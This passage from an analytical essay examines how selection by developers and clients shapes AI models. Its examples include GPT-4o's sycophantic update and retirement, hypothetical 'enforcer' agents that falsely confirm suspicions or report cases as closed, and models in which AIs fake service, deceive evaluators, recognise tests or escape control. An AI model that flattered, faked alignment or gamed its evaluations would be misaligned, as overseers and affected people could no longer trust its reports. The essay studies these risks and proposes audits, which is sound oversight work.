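Neither side of the exchange tests its predictions against a case in which people's choices changed a widely used AI model in a way they did not intend. OpenAI documented one such case. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model that most people used in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic, in that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

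OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. To produce an update, the company trains several candidate changes, tests them separately and then combines them. During reinforcement learning, each answer's score combines various signals. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such a signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

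OpenAI then had to decide whether to release the update. Its automated tests looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of people using the old one, users seemed to like the update. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers and released the update.

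Selection happened twice here, first when training favoured some kinds of answer over others, and then when managers chose one version of the model over another. At both stages, approval from users counted in favour of flattery, although nobody had asked for a flattering model and OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy. A user who clicks thumbs-up on a kind answer is a little like the man with the pointers, in that he wants a good answer today and isn't trying to change the model.

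Boudry can also cite this case for his side. He mentions sycophancy as an excess of domestication, which fits a model that tries too hard to please. People controlled every step and corrected the mistake quickly. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, three days after the release was complete. It promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B tests look good.

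OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had made several changes at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The company also said that users' saved memories sometimes made the flattery worse, but that it had no evidence they did so broadly. Because the update changed the model's weights, this was selection between versions of a model, not among instances of one with frozen weights. Still, the case shows that a company with a written rule against a trait can select for that trait by accident, and that people can like each answer they get while the overall change is bad for them. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

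The mistake was discovered within days because users could see the flattery in their own conversations. Officials who rate enforcers would often be unable to see it for themselves. Suppose that officials send an enforcer the names of programs they suspect, and one suspicion in five is wrong. A candid enforcer tells them when they are wrong, while an agreeable one always confirms the suspicion and shuts the program down. The officials approve 95% of the answers that confirm their suspicions and 50% of those that contradict them. The candid enforcer's approval rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%, or 86%. The agreeable one's is 95%, so it wins the contract even though a fifth of its shutdowns are of legitimate programs.

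If the officials later learn of some wrongful shutdowns and withdraw their approval, the agreeable enforcer's rating falls. They would have to learn of about 47% of the wrongful shutdowns for the two enforcers' ratings to be equal. They might well learn of that many, since the programs' owners will complain. The opposite error is harder to detect, because nobody complains when an official mistakes a rogue model for a harmless program and the enforcer agreeably leaves it running.

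### How GPT-4o survived its first retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), the company reversed its decision within 24 hours and restored the model for paying customers.

Users missed different things about GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed a relationship with the model, such as companionship, and about 13% expressed practical dependence, such as work routines built around it. Some posts expressed both. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style, but OpenAI had withdrawn the April update, so the users weren't defending that version.

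*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that one researcher treated users' attachment to GPT-4o as itself a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. By Godfrey-Smith's causal test, selection acted on the model's warmth, since warmth was part of the reason it stayed in service. GPT-4o answered people as its training had shaped it to, and some of them then campaigned for it, but nothing suggests that it was trying to survive.

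GPT-4o's reprieve lasted about six months, until OpenAI (2026) retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February, by which time only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. The company said that the feedback had "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2", including their personality and their support for creative work, and that it could retire GPT-4o because those improvements were in place. If GPT-4o had been curt, its users would not have asked for warmth, and its successors would presumably have been different. Warmth therefore passes the test for inheritance between versions, even if it was passed on by customers who remembered what they liked and asked for it again, and not through weights or training data.

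Retirement didn't end the campaign. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which studied a much larger collection of posts, classed 6,262 of them as about collective action, roughly 11% of those it could sort by theme. In October 2026, eight months after the retirement, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that supporters were still active. One had proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models, so that people could run GPT-4o without the company's help. The last GPT-4o models available to software developers are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

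The developer kept control throughout, which supports Boudry's position. The episode also involved harms that the model's popularity did not reflect. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) records eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The entry gives the harm as a reason for retiring the model, whereas OpenAI's announcement cites low use and better successors.

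Officials may well come to depend on an enforcer, even if few will love it as a companion. Suppose a city's staff have spent two years learning to read one enforcer's reports and have built their procedures around its categories. Replacing it would mean retraining everyone, and the new enforcer would look worse at first because nobody would know how to use it. The city may therefore extend the contract even if a rival catches more rogue models. If it does switch, it will probably ask the rival for reports in the old format, which would leave out the same information as before.

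### What control over copying prevents

As long as a developer starts every instance, an enforcer gains no advantage from being good at copying itself, unlike a program in Tierra. An enforcer that showed this ability would probably lose its contract. This removes the main process that Boudry and Friederich think would give AI an animal's drive to survive and multiply.

Central copying does not stop selection for traits that please clients, including traits that only resemble what clients want. Hendrycks would call such a trait selfish if it spread at the clients' expense, whereas Boudry would say that the clients had chosen badly. Both would expect it to spread as long as the clients didn't notice the difference.

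The protection also depends on how people exercise their control, which they may gradually hand over to software. Suppose a client sets a rule that starts ten more instances whenever the enforcers in a district report a surge in suspicious programs. A person wrote the rule, and the developer's master copy supplies every instance, so this is nominally still a breeder scenario, but no person decides on each copy. If the client runs two versions of the enforcer and one raises more false alarms, the rule will start more instances of that version. That version spreads by reporting trouble, much as Tierra's programs spread by copying themselves, even though it cannot copy itself. To remain breeders in practice, the client's staff would have to check the alarms before the rule acts on them.

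## How strong the selection could be and how to measure it

Selection for a bad trait can be too weak to matter. Take the client whose rule for starting instances favours enforcers that raise false alarms. If the false alarm rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point a year, the developer will probably replace the enforcer for some other reason before anyone notices. If it rises by a percentage point a week, the client will have a serious problem within months. Plant and animal breeders have a formula for estimating how fast selection changes a trait.

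### The breeder's equation

R = h²S

- S, the selection differential, is the average of the individuals that the breeder chose minus the average of the whole group they came from.
- R, the response, is the average of the next generation minus the average of that same group.
- h², the heritability, is the share of the chosen individuals' lead that their offspring keep. (The little 2 is part of the symbol, so nobody has to square anything.)

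Suppose a city tests five candidate versions of an enforcer, and the trait is the share of uncertain cases that a version reports as closed. The candidates average 30%. The city likes closed cases and picks the version with 38%, so S is 8 points. The developer builds next year's candidates from the winner, and they average 34%, so R is 4 points and h² is 0.5. The other 4 points of the winner's lead may have been luck in the trial, or retraining may have removed them.

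The equation is only a rough guide. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, points out that the equation relies strongly on the parents' genotypes being normally distributed, which nobody can observe directly. This assumption may fit enforcers badly, because a small edit can have a very large effect on them.

To estimate S in advance, one needs to know how far the best of several candidates usually stands out. With normally distributed scores, the best of 5 is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.87. (The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the mean.) Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for n candidates, where ln is the natural logarithm:

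(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

It gives 2.50 for 100 candidates and 3.24 for 1,000. Going from 20 candidates to 1,000 therefore doesn't even double the winner's expected lead.

### A yearly choice and a weekly choice

Suppose a developer chooses once a year among 5 versions, while a client chooses every week among 20 variants of the scaffold. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from any real enforcer.

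| | Yearly, among versions | Weekly, among scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 5 | 20 |
| Winner's expected lead (S), in standard deviations | 1.16 | 1.87 |
| Heritability (h²) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Response per round (R) | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Rounds per year | 1 | 52 |
| Response per year | 0.58 | 9.7, if variation is renewed |

Choosing weekly has a much lower heritability than choosing yearly because a week's trial is short and noisy, yet it moves the trait about 17 times as far in a year. If the scores have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, choosing yearly raises the share of uncertain cases reported as closed from 30% to 33.5% in a year, while choosing weekly raises it to about 88%. *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* divides the response to selection by the length of the breeding cycle, and lists a shorter cycle as one way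 to speed up progress.

The comparison assumes that scores vary equally in both cases and that people choose versions by the trait itself. Versions from separate training runs may differ a great deal, while twenty wordings of one instruction may hardly differ at all. If the scaffolds' scores had a standard deviation of half a point, the year's change would be about 5 points. If the city chooses by price, and low price has a correlation of only 0.2 with reporting cases as closed, the expected change is a fifth as large.

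### Why the change would level off

The figure of 9.7 depends on a steady supply of new variants. If the client only makes exact copies of the best scaffold, the gain stops at 0.19 standard deviations. Gaining as much again takes another twenty variants that differ as much as the first twenty. A language model can write these every week, whereas engineers would soon tire of it.

Animals and plants use up their variation more slowly because mating reshuffles it. According to *The “New Synthesis”*, the geneticist Alan Robertson showed that selection can change a trait by at most about 2Nₑ times the change in the first generation. Nₑ, the effective population size, is the size of an idealised population that would lose variation at the same rate as the real one. Even small populations can take many generations to reach this limit. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection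 experiment for longer limbs* describes mice bred for longer shin bones with only 14 to 16 breeding pairs per generation. Their effective population size was 46, so the limit was around 90 times the first generation's change, and the bones were still lengthening steadily at generation 17.

In other experiments, the response to selection stopped much sooner. Mice selected for running on a wheel or for building nests reached a limit at around generation 20 to 25, possibly because of opposing selection and not because variation ran out. In *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection*, researchers selected maize for flowering time. The late-flowering lines responded strongly at first, but most had almost stopped responding by generation 6, while the early-flowering lines changed more slowly and kept changing.

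Enforcers would face opposing selection too. A fleet that reported 88% of uncertain cases as closed would leave many cases for people to reopen, and the client would probably notice and start choosing enforcers differently. The trait is also limited, because no enforcer can close more than 100% of its cases.

Frozen weights also limit what a scaffold can do. In the paper on evolving models discussed earlier, Dalla Riva proves that the weights alone determine which situations a frozen model can tell apart. Prompting only selects among those distinctions. If an enforcer's weights don't let it distinguish a disguised rogue model from a video-processing job, rewording its instructions won't help, but a new tool might, by giving it different evidence. This restricts how much a scaffold can improve an enforcer more than how much it can worsen one, because reporting a case as closed too early requires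 no new ability.

### When chance outweighs selection

A short trial can easily produce a heritability of 0.1. Suppose each of the 20 scaffolds handles 60 uncertain cases in its trial week, and their true closing rates differ by a standard deviation of 2 points. Chance differences in the cases they get add a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7/60), or 5.9 points. Variances (squared standard deviations) add, so the scores have a variance of 4 + 35 = 39, and real differences account for 4/39 of it, or 10%. On average, the winner scores 11.7 points above the mean, but its true rate is only 1.2 points above the mean. In about one week out of four, the winner's true rate is below the mean.

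Over a year, most of this luck cancels out while the small real gains add up, so the expected rise after 52 weeks is about 60 points, give or take 14. The yearly choice among five versions has fewer rounds for luck to cancel out. If the scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, the expected gain of 3.5 points is about the same size as the typical effect of luck, and there is about a one in six chance that the winner really has less of the trait than the average candidate. The expected change would take about four years to reach twice the typical effect of luck, and by then the developer may have redesigned the enforcer.

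Chance also changes traits that don't affect the score. Suppose the scaffolds' rates of phoning a hospital before touching its servers also differ by a standard deviation of 2 points. Each week the client adopts whatever rate the winner has. After a year, the rate will typically have moved about 14 points up or down, so the fleet could lose a safety habit although nobody selected against it. *Understanding crop genetic diversity under modern plant breeding* describes the same problem in small breeding populations, where selection spreads favourable genes while chance fixes some less desirable ones.

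Biologists have a rule of thumb that chance dominates when Nₑ × s is below one, where Nₑ is the effective population size and s is a variant's proportional advantage. With five versions and a 5% advantage, the product is 0.25, so chance dominates. If software scores 10,000 notes separately and one kind has a 20% advantage, as the "freeze first" notes did, the product is about 2,000. This is why those notes could spread smoothly.

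Testing each scaffold on more cases reduces the effect of luck on its score. With 600 cases each instead of 60, heritability would rise to about 0.53 and the real weekly gain would rise from 1.2 points to 2.7. But larger trials strengthen selection for whatever the score rewards. If the score counts reported closures without verifying them, false closures spread faster with larger trials.

### Cowen's demand for a model

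Hendrycks used mostly words, rather than formal models, to argue that selection favours selfish AI. In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked why he hadn't relied more on models, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. Cowen wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and that anyone who puts the probability of doom above 80% ought to build one. He wanted it to include two things. First, people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. Some people might want ruthless AIs, but most employers don't look for ruthless assistants. Second, people can give AIs incentives like those in an employment contract. Risk-averse AIs might shirk too much but still do a fair amount of work, and if they shirked altogether people might stop investing in them. Two months later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*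 (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, restated the argument in words.

Several models have since taken up Cowen's first point. In Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), AIs design their successors, and people decide how much computing power each successor gets. That amount is its fitness. Fitness need not rise, because each AI might design a worse successor. But it approaches the highest reachable value if that value is finite and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever copies itself. A developer who keeps every old master copy and can go back to any of them has something similar to locked copies.

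Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of two independent parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the AI. The total reaches its maximum only when both parts do, so evolution produces AIs that are both capable and deceptive. This result would not apply if laboratories caught and punished deception, as Boudry expects, because deception would then lower fitness. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement, but acknowledges that AIs could still exploit flaws in the tests. For enforcers, this would mean renewing contracts based on how many planted rogue models each version finds, not on how much officials like its reports.

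*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models selection among AIs when people sometimes misjudge them. An AI that serves people gives up some of the resources it could use to multiply. If people help all AIs equally, selection never favours serving them. If people penalise AIs that look self-serving, the result depends on the size of the penalty. In the paper's example, genuine service reduces an AI's growth by 10%, faking it by 15% and escaping human control by 20%, and people misjudge 10% of cases. Selection then favours genuine service only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56% of growth. With a weaker penalty, openly selfish AIs grow faster. With a stronger one, fakers do, because people sometimes penalise an honest AI by mistake but never penalise a faker. By the same formula, if people misjudged fewer than about 5.6% of cases, even the maximum penalty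 would not favour faking. A city that cancels contracts at the first bad report should therefore make sure that its reports are accurate.

Lo and Zhao also estimate how fast the population would change by simulating what happens after people stop penalising selfish AIs. Under three sets of assumptions, the median time for the population to come close to its new long-run state ranged from 600 to 2,200 generations. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which they put at three months to a year, so even the fastest case would take about 150 years. Notes or scaffolds that change every week or every night would take much less time. Under their formula, a rare variant needs on average at least ln(1/z) ÷ g rounds to catch up with its rival, where z is its starting number divided by the rival's and g is its growth advantage per round. The formula agrees with the 17 nights that the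 "freeze first" notes took to fill half the notebook.

Learning also speeds up adaptation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a companion paper by Lo and Zhao, simulates a population in which only 1 individual in 10,000 already behaves in the best way for a changed environment. In the simulation, selection alone took about 145 generations to remove 99% of the loss in growth. This fell to 22 generations when individuals also learned and passed on what they had learned, and to about 6 when they also tried out one variant of their own behaviour each generation. Trying ten variants reduced it only to about 4. If the evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour, however, trying more variants moves individuals towards that behaviour faster. Selection by real results can still correct the population, but very slowly if the wrong behaviour is close to the right one.

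Identical copies in a fleet also face the same risks at the same time. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an environment that rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%, and only copies that did the rewarded thing reproduce. A single copy does best by always completing the task, but a line of copies that always does so dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The line that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% put conduct first. A developer who runs 10,000 identical enforcers takes a similar risk, because one scandal could end every contract at once. The model is an extreme case, since unrewarded copies leave no successors at all.

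These papers mostly leave Cowen's second point open. Lo and Zhao's penalties are a kind of incentive, but unlike a worker under a contract, the AIs in their model don't reason about them. Lo and Zhao also say their main inputs, including how accurately people judge AIs, are hard to estimate, so their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

### Rana and Singh's assessment

The letter by Rana and Singh, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, proposes that developers add an "evolvability risk assessment" to their existing safety checks. It would look for five properties:

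1. The system can copy itself or start new instances without a person.
2. Prompts, memories or other parts of the system persist and pass on.
3. Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning or making new tools.
4. Something selects, such as rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, market performance, survival or the evasion of controls.
5. The system can act on the outside world through browsers, command lines, cloud servers, robots or an institution's procedures.

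Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, merged models, reward models and deployment settings. They propose fixed conditions for release. The system must not acquire cloud servers or deploy itself unsupervised, and it must pass shutdown tests, chosen in advance, that check whether it still accepts correction in unfamiliar conditions. Its developer must have independent logs of its high-risk actions and be able to revoke any variant and run it in an isolated environment.

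The letter reports no data, and most of its conditions are either met or not, so checking them can show that selection is possible but not how fast it would work. Some of the conditions would also need adapting for enforcers, since an enforcer confined to an isolated environment cannot remove anything from other people's servers.

### Tests an overseer could run

An overseer, such as a regulator or an independent auditor, could estimate the speed with a few measurements. The basic one is to test every version, scaffold and set of notes on the same fixed cases, some with planted rogue models and others with legitimate jobs, so that the overseer knows the right answers. The developer must not train on these cases, and it would help to mix them into ordinary work, because an enforcer that recognises a test may behave better than usual. The overseer would need about 2,800 cases per version to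 have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 33.5%.

Plant scientists use a method that would give the heritability as well. In *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching*, researchers selected thale cress plants for ten generations and kept control populations alongside them. Each generation, they measured how far the selected plants had moved from the controls. They plotted the accumulated response against the accumulated selection differential, took the slope as the heritability, and resampled the data 1,000 times to estimate its uncertainty. If a city's chosen enforcers scored a total of 28 points above the average candidate on some trait over four years, and the trait rose by 14 points relative to the control, the heritability would be 0.5. The original version of the software would be a good control, because its weights will not have changed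 and the developer can run it on the same cases on the same day as the newer version.

The overseer could next compare how often related and unrelated versions make the same mistakes. The unrelated versions should include some from the same company, since these can resemble each other without descent. Suppose a parent and its child make the same mistake in 60% of the cases that either gets wrong, unrelated versions from the same company in 45%, and versions from different companies in 20%. The 25-point difference between the last two figures then comes from the company's common methods, and only the 15-point difference between the first two suggests descent.

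An overseer could use deployment records to tell whether the trait is spreading by selection. If the records show how many instances of each configuration the client ran at the start and end of the year, and which configurations replaced which, the Price equation separates the effect of clients' choices from changes within each line. Suppose the average rate of false closures rises from 10% to 14%, and the covariance term, which measures the effect of clients' choices, accounts for one point. The other three points came from edits and retraining, so changing how clients buy enforcers would address only a quarter of the increase.

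The overseer could test whether the false closures themselves won the contracts by showing officials pairs of reports that differ only in those closures and seeing which enforcer they would renew. For a shared notebook, it could also add a meaningless phrase to 5% of the notes. Because the phrase has no effect, changes in its share would show how far a note can spread by luck or by being next to useful notes.

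### Three designs compared

The table applies Rana and Singh's five properties to three ways of building an enforcer.

| Property | Sealed weights, no memory | Frozen weights, shared memory | Yearly retraining on enforcement records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies itself | No | No, though software copies its notes | No |
| Traits persist | Only what the developer put in the master copy and scaffold | Also what instances write down | Also what retraining takes from the records |
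| Variation | None until an engineer changes something | New notes every night | New candidate versions every year |
| Selection | The client keeps or drops the version | Also the nightly scores | Also training rewards and the developer's choice of candidate |
| Acts on the outside world | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these enforcers copies itself and all of them act on other people's servers, so the designs differ only in persistence, variation and selection. A regulator who just counted each design's properties would score shared memory and yearly retraining the same, even though notes in shared memory go through 365 rounds of selection a year and retrained versions go through one. The assessment would be more useful if it also recorded the length of each round, the number of variants and their heritability.

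The sealed enforcer leaves the least room for selection. A client can still pick a bad version, but the enforcer will not get worse from one night to the next. If the developer eventually builds a successor from its records, the sealed enforcer becomes a case of the retraining design with longer gaps between versions.

Shared memory allows the fastest change, but it is also the easiest to inspect. People can read the notes, and the overseer can run the fixed cases with last month's notebook and again with tonight's, using the same weights. Any difference in the results beyond random sampling must come from the notes.

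Counting each yearly retraining as one round of selection is misleading, because a single training run can include thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning, each of which selects among attempts. The overseer would need to test copies saved at intervals during training as well as the finished version. Many developers would want to combine the two designs and retrain each year on what the notebook has collected. The best time to run the fixed cases on the notebook would then be just before retraining, when the developer can still keep a bad rule out of the new weights by deleting a few lines of text.
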